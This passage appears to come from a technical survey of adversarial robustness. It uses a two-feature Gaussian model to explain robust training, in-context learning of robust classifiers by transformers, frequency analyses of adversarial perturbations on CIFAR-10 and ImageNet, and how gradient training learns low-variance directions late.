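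They tested this with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, random noise and ℓ2 adversarial training at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As the robust training got stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it hardly changed. Beyond some strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

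Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful the gradients looked by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which changes would make a noisy picture more probable for its class. On a standard measure of perceptual similarity, the match between the gradients and the model's output improved with robustness up to an intermediate strength, then declined.

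The ridge acts in a similar order. At a budget of 0.25 in the running example, it keeps 84% of the weight on the high-variance feature and 5% on the low-variance one, and only a much larger ridge shrinks both substantially. The two accounts differ on whether robust training should reduce accuracy. Directions off the surface carry no information about the class, so suppressing them should not reduce accuracy, as with the useless third feature added to the running example earlier. The low-variance feature is informative, and suppressing it lowers accuracy by 10 points at this budget. The CIFAR-10 networks stayed accurate while off-surface sensitivity fell, which favours the off-manifold account for the early part of the change. This evidence is not conclusive, because an autoencoder tends to reconstruct high-variance directions first and so may treat an informative low-variance direction as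 lying off the surface.

Their theory also includes the claim that the most accurate classifier's gradient lies on the "signal manifold" and excludes the background of a picture. This rules out very little in the running example, where both features carry information about the class, so a gradient of (1, 20) qualifies. The suppressor example contradicts the claim as stated, because the most accurate classifier there uses a feature that fits their definition of background. The claim holds only if the background is independent of the object as well as of the label.

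Several later methods build on these ideas. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find plausible changes to a picture that would alter its classification, and cites off-manifold robustness as the reason for choosing them. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, motivated partly by an earlier result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of x to every class's score, which changes the gradient of each score but not the predicted probabilities. This changes the single-score gradient in α(x) but not the gradient of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues plotted.

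### Aligned with the means, or meaningful to people

None of these studies measured the angle between a network's gradient and the difference between two class means. For varied photographs, that difference would be a blur, which few people would call a good explanation of why a picture shows a dog. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) attributes the visual quality of robust gradients to their being closer to the image manifold. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes work that defines an interpretable gradient as one pointing from an input towards its nearest neighbour in the opposite class. That direction is a closer analogue of μ, and training gradients to follow it improved robustness over ordinary training.

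The peak in perceptual similarity is the clearest sign that the two claims differ. In the Gaussian model, the angle between the input gradient and μ keeps shrinking as the Euclidean budget grows, but Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients looked less natural again under very strong robust training. Part of the peak may come from the comparison itself. Their diffusion model estimates the distribution of images with added noise, and this noise acts like a fixed ridge in the Gaussian model. As the budget grows, a robust gradient would best match the rule with that ridge at one intermediate budget and then move past it towards μ.

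Etmann and colleagues likewise warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Most pixels in MNIST images are black and have the value zero, so they add nothing to xᵀg, even where the network relies on the absence of a stroke. Merely shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the alignment.

Sparsity cannot replace human judgement either. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the Gini index of CIFAR-10 gradients from 0.49 to 0.68. It also made the explanations less stable in one respect, because they could change noticeably between similar inputs even when the network's output barely changed. Adding a blurring step inside the network reduced this instability and left the Gini index at 0.67. In a user study, 65 participants perceived the gradient maps from networks with this step as more sufficient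 and trustworthy, although these maps were no sparser than those from adversarial training alone.

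## Linear transformers trained on many Gaussian tasks

Adversarial training finds the robust optimal classifier for one pair of Gaussian classes, but it must be repeated when the classes change. Kumano studies a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, that is trained on many such problems and then solves a new one without updating its parameters. It does this through in-context learning. Its input contains N labelled examples of the new task, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query, and it uses the demonstrations to predict the query's label.

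The tasks are rotated copies of one Gaussian problem. For each task, Kumano draws a random rotation U, so the classes have means ±Uμ and covariance UΣUᵀ. Every task has the same variance and class difference along each eigenvector, but the eigenvectors point in new directions. Any fixed weight vector therefore has an accuracy of 50% averaged over all rotations. The adversary perturbs the query within a Euclidean budget but leaves the demonstrations unchanged.

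### What each layer adds

An attention layer updates each item in the input with a weighted sum over other items, where the weights depend on scores for how well the items match. Ordinary transformers pass these scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores as the weights.

With the simplest parameters, each demonstration xₙ votes for its own label yₙ, and its vote counts in proportion to its inner product with the query x:

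(1/N) Σₙ yₙ(xₙᵀx) = (average of yₙxₙ)ᵀx

We omit the rotation U from here on. The average of yₙxₙ approaches the class mean as N grows, so one layer classifies along μ. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, gives the same classifier. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that single layers of linear attention trained on regression tasks learn to approximately implement this step.

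The first layer also updates the label entries of the demonstrations, from yₙ to yₙ + ξμᵀxₙ, where ξ is a parameter. When the second layer repeats the vote with these new entries, it adds a multiple of

average of (yₙ + ξμᵀxₙ)xₙ = μ + ξ(Σ + μμᵀ)μ

to the weights. The only new ingredient is Σμ, since μμᵀμ is just a multiple of μ. Each further layer multiplies by Σ once more, so L layers can build combinations of μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ.

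No layer computes the matrix inverse in the robust optimum (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is the ridge, but a combination c₀μ + c₁Σμ + c₂Σ²μ + … can equal this optimum. The combination multiplies the component of μ along an eigenvector with variance s² by the polynomial c₀ + c₁s² + c₂s⁴ + …, which has to equal 1/(s² + τ) only at the variances where μ has a component. If there are r such distinct variances, r terms are enough, because a polynomial with r coefficients can take any values at r points. Kumano proves that the robust optimum needs all r terms.

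In the running example, with means (1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, r is 2. The likelihood rule is 101μ − 100Σμ, and the best classifier at a budget of 0.25 is about 4.9μ − 4.1Σμ. A single layer can only classify along μ, which gives a robust accuracy of 78.4% at that budget, compared with the best possible 80.1%.

In the construction above, a single number ξ sets all the coefficients, so a transformer with r layers is not guaranteed to reach the right combination. Kumano's proof uses different parameters that handle the variances one at a time. Each layer except the last sets the weight along one eigenvector of Σ + μμᵀ and then deletes that component from the inputs, so later layers cannot disturb it. The last layer sets the one remaining weight and rescales the others.

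The proof shows that r layers are enough, but fewer may be enough too. When layers transform the inputs as well as the label entries, the powers of Σ build up faster, and two layers can produce Σ³μ.

### What training finds

Suppose the model has at least r layers and trains adversarially on T tasks with N demonstrations each. Kumano proves that, for every rotation, its robust error then exceeds the lowest possible by at most the order of

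1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. The first term is the usual error of an average over T random tasks. The second comes from estimating the new task's orientation. This estimate is typically off by about 1/√N, but near the best direction the error rate grows only with the square of the deviation. In this bound, extra demonstrations cannot make up for too few training tasks.

With standard training on unlimited tasks and demonstrations, the same model computes the likelihood rule, Σ⁻¹μ, for every new task. Its robust error is therefore above the minimum at every positive budget, unless r = 1, when the likelihood rule also minimizes robust error. The excess error equals the avoidable loss of the linear account, which is 30 points in the running example at a budget of 0.25. More capacity and data would not remove it, because the standard objective has a different optimum from the adversarial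 one. They also would not recover the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The theorems rely on all tasks sharing μ and Σ up to a rotation, so the model can learn the right ridge once, during pretraining, and needs the demonstrations only to infer the orientation. The combination 4.9μ − 4.1Σμ is right for variances of 1 and 0.01. If the noisy feature had variance 2 in a new task, the same coefficients would give it a weight with the wrong sign, −3.3.

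They also describe the parameters with the lowest training loss, which an optimiser may not find. Kumano proves convergence of gradient-based training only for two-layer models with r of at most 2, when training adjusts a single matrix in the last layer. The weights on the query are then a linear function of that matrix plus a constant, which makes the adversarial loss convex. For training without an adversary, *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2024) proves that gradient descent on a single layer reaches the global minimum, but leaves the question open for deeper models.

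Robust prediction can also require many more demonstrations than standard prediction. Suppose μ has length of order √d, the variances lie between fixed constants, and the adversary's budget is only a constant less than ‖μ‖₂. When d is large, one demonstration brings the standard error within any fixed margin of its minimum, but doing the same for the robust error takes on the order of √d demonstrations. A single demonstration estimates μ with an error about as long as μ itself. This hardly matters without an attack, because the classes are so far apart, but it does matter when an adversary cancels all but a constant part of the class difference. Schmidt and colleagues found the same √d scaling for ordinary training examples, and low-variance directions play no part here either.

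### The synthetic test

Kumano tested the theory with d = 100. Ten directions have class means from 0.1 to 1 and variances from 0.01 to 10, and the other 90 carry no information, with a variance of one millionth. The paper's ε of 0.08 corresponds to a Euclidean budget of 0.8. The likelihood rule weights the lowest-variance informative direction 100 times as heavily as the highest-variance one, while the robust optimum weights the two almost equally.

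The table shows the results for ten-layer models trained on 1,000 tasks. The last row follows from the formulas for the two rules.

| Demonstrations | Standard training: standard / robust accuracy | Adversarial training: standard / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |
| Optimum for each kind of training | 99.3% / 5.4% | 94.3% / 77.8% |

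The adversarially trained model comes within a fraction of a point of its optimum. In larger runs, the direction of its weights matched the robust optimum almost exactly. The standard model becomes more accurate and more fragile with more demonstrations, as the Gaussian account predicts, but it remains far less fragile than the likelihood rule. Its robust accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points at 1,000 demonstrations. A likely reason is that training stopped well before the weights reached Σ⁻¹μ, because the last percentage point of standard accuracy barely changes the training loss.

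Kumano found that two layers were already close to the optimum even though r is 10, so depth mattered less than the theorem might suggest. This fits the faster build-up of powers described above. On this problem, classifying along μ, as a single layer does, gives 70.8% robust accuracy, and the best combination of μ and Σμ gives 75.5%.

This experiment provides little evidence about transfer to new rotations, because Kumano restricted each layer to four trainable numbers, chosen so that the model treats all rotations alike. Any such model performs equally well on old and new rotations, however it is trained. The experiment does test whether training finds the right ridge.

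### Softmax transformers on images

Kumano then trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention and the usual non-linear layers on pairs of image classes. Each input held 50 demonstrations per class, and the ten test classes did not appear in pretraining. The results are averages over five runs:

| Data and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
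| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256, standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining thus helps on classes the model has never seen, even though real image classes are not rotated copies of one Gaussian problem. But robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely above 50%, which a model could reach by always giving the same answer, since each task has two equally frequent classes. The Caltech-256 result is more convincing, and adversarial pretraining lowers standard accuracy there by only 3.4 points.

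Kumano represents each image by its 512 leading principal components, without rescaling them, and lets the adversary move them by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3. A pixel change of the same length could do no more damage, because the model's input contains only these components. The images have 12,288 pixel values, so the preprocessing discards most directions, namely those with the lowest variance. The remaining vulnerability therefore lies entirely in the higher-variance directions.

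The robust accuracies are also less certain than those on synthetic data. A linear transformer's score is linear in the query, so Kumano could compute the worst perturbation exactly. For the softmax models, Kumano searched for successful attacks using two procedures with 100 steps each, and a better search could only lower the measured accuracies. Kumano did not compare the softmax models' input gradients with the ridge formula, so it is unknown whether these models compute anything like it.

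### The earlier single-layer result

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, had already studied a single layer of linear attention under an ℓ∞ attack. In each of their d pretraining tasks, a different feature equals the label y. The other features are drawn uniformly between 0 and yλ for a small λ, so they have the same sign as the label but are small. The training loss is the negative of the average margin, and all parameters must lie between 0 and 1.

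They solve this training problem exactly for certain budgets. The standard model gives every feature the same weight. At a budget equal to the average of the class means over all features, the adversarially trained model weights each feature roughly in proportion to its class mean, plus a term for its covariance with the other features. On a new task with strong features of size α and weak ones of size β, an attack of size β defeats the standard model once there are more than about α/β weak features per strong one. The adversarially trained model withstands the attack up to about (α/β)² weak features per strong one. For α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these limits are 20 and 400, ignoring constants.

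Neither model divides by the variance, because the linear loss rewards only a large average margin. The standard model is fragile because it pools many weak features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, not because of low variance. The 2026 theory does connect in-context learning to the likelihood rule, and it bounds the robust error itself. Kumano and colleagues bound only the average margin under attack, which can be positive even if the model is often wrong.

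A single layer also fails completely against strong attacks. Above a certain attack budget, its best parameters are all zero, so it always outputs zero. For λ = 0.1, this budget falls from 0.94 with 20 features to 0.08 with 10,000. Yet a simple rule, taking the sign of the feature with the largest absolute value, handles every one of these tasks at budgets below 0.5.

On pairs of MNIST digits, with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered standard accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy only from 21% to 34%, which is worse than always predicting the same class. For these tests, Kumano and colleagues used the parameters from their theorem rather than pretraining on images.

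### Attacks on the demonstrations

The demonstrations are clean in both papers. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* instead considers an adversary who alters the prompt to force a particular output. Linear transformers and models with the GPT-2 architecture were both vulnerable, and adversarial training significantly improved their robustness.

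Altered demonstrations can also serve as a defence. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied TabPFN and TabICL, two in-context learners for tabular data. Gradually replacing their demonstrations with adversarially perturbed ones made them more robust on several benchmarks without changing their weights. Kumano and colleagues prove that perturbed demonstrations do not help their standard single-layer model, but that model gives all features equal weight whatever the demonstrations contain. The Gaussian model suggests why a more adaptive learner could benefit. If the perturbations shift the class means in the demonstrations by the adversary's best shift z, a learner that applies the likelihood rule to those demonstrations obtains Σ⁻¹(μ − z), the robust optimal classifier.

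## Natural images: variance, frequency and adversarial perturbations

The principal components of a data set are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, ordered from highest to lowest variance. For photographs, the first few are broad gradients of light and dark, and the last are patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. This is because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so they vary together far more than they differ, like the two correlated features in the earlier example.

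The same reasoning extends to whole images. The covariance of two pixels depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, and hardly on where they are in the image. Apart from edge effects, multiplying such a covariance matrix by a wave pattern only rescales the wave, so the eigenvectors are waves. Each wave has a spatial frequency, the number of cycles that fit across the image, and the variance along the wave is called the power at that frequency. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, since each cycle needs at least two pixels.

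Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found the power concentrated at low frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) states that the amplitude of the waves in an image follows a power law. By a common rule of thumb, amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, so variance is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Variance then drops by a factor of about 12,500 between 1 and 112 cycles, and by a factor of 256 over the range of frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. By comparison, the two variances in the running example differ by a factor of 100.

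MNIST is more extreme. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the last 74 of its 784 principal components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, because the border pixels are almost always black.

### What the Gaussian model predicts for images

Splitting an image into waves preserves Euclidean length, so a Euclidean adversary pays the same price at every frequency. For a component with variance s² and class mean m, the likelihood rule has weight m/s², and the best attack is proportional to the weights. Its spectrum therefore depends on how fast the class difference shrinks as the patterns get finer:

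- If m is proportional to s, all components are equally informative and the attack consists mostly of fine patterns.
- If m is proportional to s², the attack has the same strength in every component.
- If m falls faster than s², the attack consists mostly of coarse patterns.

In the middle case, fine detail still matters a great deal. Under the rule of thumb, doubling the frequency divides a component's contribution, (m/s)², by four, but each octave has four times as many components as the one below, so every octave adds the same amount to the squared separation between the classes.

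The model does not predict that adversarial perturbations are always high-frequency, but it does limit how small a coarse one can be. Standard accuracy is Φ(M), where M = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), and any perturbation that takes a class mean to the decision boundary has a Mahalanobis length of at least M. At 97.7% accuracy, M is about 2, so an attack along one component must move it by at least two of its standard deviations, which is a large change in a coarse pattern but can be a tiny one in a fine pattern.

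For a grey photograph 224 pixels wide with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel, the rule of thumb gives a component at f cycles per image a standard deviation of about 10/f. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which is common for ImageNet, limits a perturbation's Euclidean length to at most 3.5. By this rough calculation, a perturbation can shift a component by two standard deviations only if the component's frequency is above about 6 cycles per image.

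### Trucks and frogs

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for fragile but predictive linear features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. A linear feature, scaled to variance one, is

f(x) = aᵀx/‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa)

and Σ is here the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. Under attack, its average agreement with the label is

E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖∗/‖a‖_Σ

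The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is its non-robustness. For a principal component with standard deviation s and a Euclidean perturbation budget ε, the second term is ε/s, so low-variance components are fragile.

Goh plotted the robustness and usefulness of every component. The high-frequency components were necessarily less robust, but they were also less useful. No single component was both fragile and highly predictive. Nothing in these images corresponds to the precise feature in the running example, which separates the classes better than the noisy feature does.

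Goh found such features only by combining many components. The first construction adds up all components below some level of robustness, after flipping signs where necessary so that each correlates positively with the label. This works like the earlier example in which a hundred weak features replaced the precise one. If 400 uncorrelated components have the same standard deviation s and each has a correlation of 0.03 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.6, while its non-robustness is still ε/s.

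The second construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the first has standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5 with the label, and the second has standard deviation 0.01 and no correlation with the label. An attack with a budget of 0.25 reduces the first feature's agreement with the label to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so that feature is robust. A mixture of the two with weights 0.1 and 0.9 is almost as useful, with a correlation of 0.498, but its non-robustness is 2.25. The mixture meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its fragile part is uncorrelated with the label. Tanay and Griffin's boundaries that tilt without gaining accuracy are mixtures of this kind.

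In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues argued that their experiment with relabelled images rules out such mixtures as the explanation for what networks learn.

### Training on relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the relabelled training set described earlier, in which an ordinary network assigns each slightly perturbed image to its new class. One version gave each CIFAR-10 image a random new class, and the other used a fixed permutation of the original classes. Ordinary training gave 63.3% accuracy on unmodified test images with the random classes and 43.7% with the permuted ones, compared with 95.3% with the original training set and 10% for guessing.

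If networks relied on mixtures like Goh's, the perturbation would change only the fragile, useless part. With a fixed permutation, the robust part would still indicate the original class, so a second network would learn to associate that part with the wrong label and do badly on real images.

The experiment also works in the running example. If we give every input a random new label, push it towards that label along the likelihood rule's weights, and fit Fisher's discriminant to the result, the new rule has 76.3% accuracy on the original data. If the new label is always the opposite of the old one and each push has length 0.5, the accuracy is 94.4%. The push moves the precise feature's mean well past zero and barely changes the noisy feature's mean.

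When the new labels are random, a network could also learn from robust features, because the attack can shift them slightly towards the new class. Goh tested this in a companion comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), by training a linear classifier on ten features from a robust linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% test accuracy with random labels but only 6.8%, which is below chance, with the fixed permutation. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the figure for the ImageNet subset rather than CIFAR-10.) The 43.7% accuracy with the fixed permutation is therefore the more reliable evidence for predictive, fragile features.

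Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the training and got lower accuracies, 46.8% and 21.9%. They also tested the networks on images built to contain only the features a robust network uses. Networks trained with random labels reached 21% to 23% on these images, and those trained with the permutation reached 11% to 14%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated artefacts. Only the permutation figures are free of leakage, and they are only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. The corresponding figures on nine ImageNet classes are more convincing, at 22% to 24% against 11% for guessing.

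*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful nonrobust features in medical scans. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) finds ordinary test images that a standard network misclassifies because of fragile features, while a robust network classifies them correctly. We should expect some such cases even if the fragile features help overall. In the running example, the likelihood rule is wrong and the best robust classifier for a budget of 0.25 is right on about 0.5% of unperturbed inputs, although the likelihood rule's total error is far lower.

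The relabelling experiments show that fragile features can be predictive, but they do not measure the variance along those features. Researchers have examined the perturbations themselves to measure that variance.

### Principal components of adversarial images

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, rescaled images so that every principal component had variance one, and found that adversarial images had unusually large coefficients on the low-ranked components. Their detector uses only the spread of those coefficients, starting from the 700th component on MNIST, the 2,500th on CIFAR-10 and the 10,000th on Tiny ImageNet. For attacks with many small steps, the detector scored an adversarial image higher than a clean one 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% of the time on the three datasets. For attacks with a single large step, it did so 100% of the time on all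 three.

This is weaker support for the Gaussian account than it looks, because the test would also flag perturbations unrelated to the classifier. Random noise, for example, has the same variance in every direction, so dividing by the tiny standard deviations of the last components produces large values for it too.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison with a stronger attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST they saw the same difference and traced it to the black border, which typical attacks make slightly grey. On CIFAR-10 they detected no difference. Perturbation size may explain part of the disagreement. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an average Euclidean length of 0.43 for their unconstrained CIFAR-10 attack, while Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.17 on a different network.

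Carlini and Wagner also tested what happens when a classifier cannot use low-variance components. Fooling a small, fully connected MNIST network given only the first 25 components took, on average, a perturbation almost three times as large as fooling one given all 784, but the 25-component network was still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network. Projecting the images onto the leading components before giving them to a convolutional network did not make that network more robust.

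### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ

Fine detail can cause the vulnerability that the Gaussian model describes only if it helps predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed. People could barely see what remained, but the networks reached 50% accuracy across a thousand classes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show CIFAR-10 images that a network classifies correctly from their high frequencies alone but misclassifies from their low frequencies alone, even though the low-frequency versions look almost like the originals. When they trained networks on only low or only high frequencies and tested them on ordinary images, the low-frequency networks reached 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on the cutoff, and the high-frequency networks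 only 9% to 20%. The high-frequency results probably understate how informative high frequencies are, because a network trained without low frequencies has never learned to ignore them, and they are by far the strongest part of the signal in ordinary images.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. They confined ℓ∞ attacks to chosen frequencies and measured the accuracy of 18-layer networks. Attacks on ordinary networks worked best at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. This difference remained when they shrank the larger images, so image size did not explain it, and it also appeared with a different architecture.

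They also trained networks on images with randomly chosen frequencies missing. Removing 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had almost no effect except on CIFAR-10. So the networks were vulnerable to perturbations at roughly the frequencies that were informative for classifying their data.

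Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance from test images to the decision boundary in different frequency bands. For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation within a narrow band that changes the network's classification. They took the bands from the discrete cosine transform, whose waves are close to the principal components of images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was near at low frequencies and far at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance was fairly uniform across frequencies.

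Two further experiments show that the data cause this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues exchanged the high and low frequencies of every MNIST and ImageNet image before training, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, though the pattern did not reverse exactly. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without high frequencies, and it became insensitive to those frequencies but still had 89.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had only 27.5% accuracy on images without high frequencies.

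In the Gaussian model, the distance to the boundary along a component is M²s²/m, where s² is the variance along that component and m is the class difference. If the distance is the same for all components, as on CIFAR-10, m must shrink in proportion to the variance. On ImageNet, m would have to shrink faster than the variance. A Gaussian likelihood rule can therefore reproduce both patterns, but only if the class means differ between the two data sets, because the covariance has a similar shape in both.

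The limit on coarse attacks is a harder test of the model. The lowest band that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues examined on ImageNet lies entirely below the 6 cycles per image estimated above. If a perturbation confined to that band and within the usual budget changes a network's answer, the network is more fragile than a Gaussian likelihood rule with 97.7% accuracy could be. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the distances as plain lengths, so the comparison would also require the standard deviation of the images in that band. The frequencies that Maiya and colleagues call low make up half the spectrum and extend well above 6 cycles per image, so successful attacks at those frequencies do not contradict the model.

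Later measurements also show that the data set matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks vulnerable at both ends of the spectrum and Tiny ImageNet networks mainly at low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares perturbation spectra for current architectures. Without adversarial training, a vision transformer (a transformer that takes pieces of an image as input) relied less on high frequencies when trained on ImageNet than when trained on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet model still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one.

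*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using 400 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and those restricted to high frequencies were also highly effective. Successful attacks on these models therefore don't require low-variance directions, at least at this budget, which is twice the usual one for ImageNet.

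### What adversarial training changes

The best robust classifier under a Euclidean budget divides the ordinary weight on each component by 1 + τ/s², where τ is the ridge and s² is the component's variance. Fine patterns have the smallest variance, so they lose the largest share of their weight, whatever the class means are. This prediction applies to every data set, and measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary furthest away at high frequencies on all three, even though it was already distant there on two of them.

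This surprised them because the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content. They suggested that networks are very sensitive to the exact positions of training examples, so small changes in some directions can make a network ignore others. The Gaussian model gives a simpler possible explanation. In the running example with a budget of 0.5, 84% of the perturbation's squared length falls on the noisy feature, because most of the class difference lies there. Yet the ridge divides the weight on that feature by only 1.85, while it divides the weight on the precise feature by 86.

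The model also predicts that becoming more robust to high-frequency changes makes a classifier less robust to low-frequency ones. For the best classifier at a perturbation budget of 0.25, the distance from a class mean to the boundary rises from 0.25 to 1.06 along the precise feature but falls from 5 to 1.23 along the noisy one. Yin and colleagues observed something similar on CIFAR-10 when they added random noise of a fixed length, restricted to different frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the error from high-frequency noise. For noise in a narrow band at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 90% and the adversarially trained network's to 73%.

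Yin and colleagues found that the perturbations that fool the ordinary network are spread evenly over all frequencies, whereas those that fool the adversarially trained network are concentrated at low frequencies, like natural images. A robust linear classifier would show the same change if the class difference m is concentrated at low frequencies, because a strong ridge makes the weights nearly proportional to m.

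On images, removing fine patterns helps much less than adversarial training, which suggests that these patterns are not the main cause of vulnerability. In the running example it helps almost as much, and a classifier that ignores the precise feature comes within three points of the best possible robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a CIFAR-10 network, which makes it respond less to high frequencies. Under an iterated ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while clean accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. Carlini and Wagner's convolutional networks gained nothing from the projection, and Kumano's ordinary transformers remained vulnerable on images reduced to their 512 leading components.

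Part of the explanation may be that the variance of images falls gradually as frequency rises. After a filter removes the finest patterns, the finest remaining ones become the new low-variance directions, whereas the running example has only one such direction to remove. But Yin and colleagues found that their ordinary network was sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. They expect an attacker to find errors easily among low frequencies too, so they consider defences such as JPEG compression unpromising.

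*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) provides similar evidence from eleven networks that were not adversarially trained. Their training was instead guided by recordings of brain activity, which can make networks harder to fool. The paper measures the spectrum of successful perturbations in six frequency bands up to 112 cycles per image, using about 1,900 images per network. It concludes that the gain in robustness can be separated from the change in which frequencies the networks rely on.

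## How gradient training weights low-variance directions

The Gaussian account assumes that ordinary training produces the likelihood rule. Gradient descent eventually reaches that rule, but it learns the low-variance directions last, and the classifier is more robust until it has learned them.

To see this, take the squared loss ½(wᵀx − y)². Averaged over both classes, its gradient is Sw − μ, where

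S = Σ + μμᵀ

is the covariance of the two classes taken together. If the weights start at zero and the steps are very small, training follows dw/dt = μ − Sw, which has the solution

w(t) = (I − e^(−tS))S⁻¹μ

Let t be the number of steps times the step size. At the start of training, w(t) is about tμ, so the classifier initially uses the direction μ. As t grows, w(t) converges to S⁻¹μ. This equals Σ⁻¹μ divided by 1 + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so it points in the same direction as the likelihood rule. At time t, the weight along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue q is a fraction 1 − e^(−qt) of its final value.

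In the running example, with means ±(1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01, S has eigenvalues of 2.02 and 0.030. The second eigenvector lies within 6° of the precise feature's axis, and the weight along it takes 68 times as long to learn as the weight along the first. Larger steps don't help much, because gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2/2.02, or about 0.99.

| Training time t | Weight on the precise feature, with the other set to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 |
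|---|---|---|---|
| just after the start | 0.2 | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| 5.3 | 1.17 | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| 50 | 10.7 | 98.4% | 62.2% |
| 100 | 17.2 | 98.7% | 52.6% |
| no limit | 20 | 98.7% | 49.9% |

After t = 50, standard accuracy rises by only 0.3 points while robust accuracy falls by 12 points. The classifier loses most of its robustness during this period, but someone tracking only standard accuracy would see training level off.

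### Early stopping as a ridge

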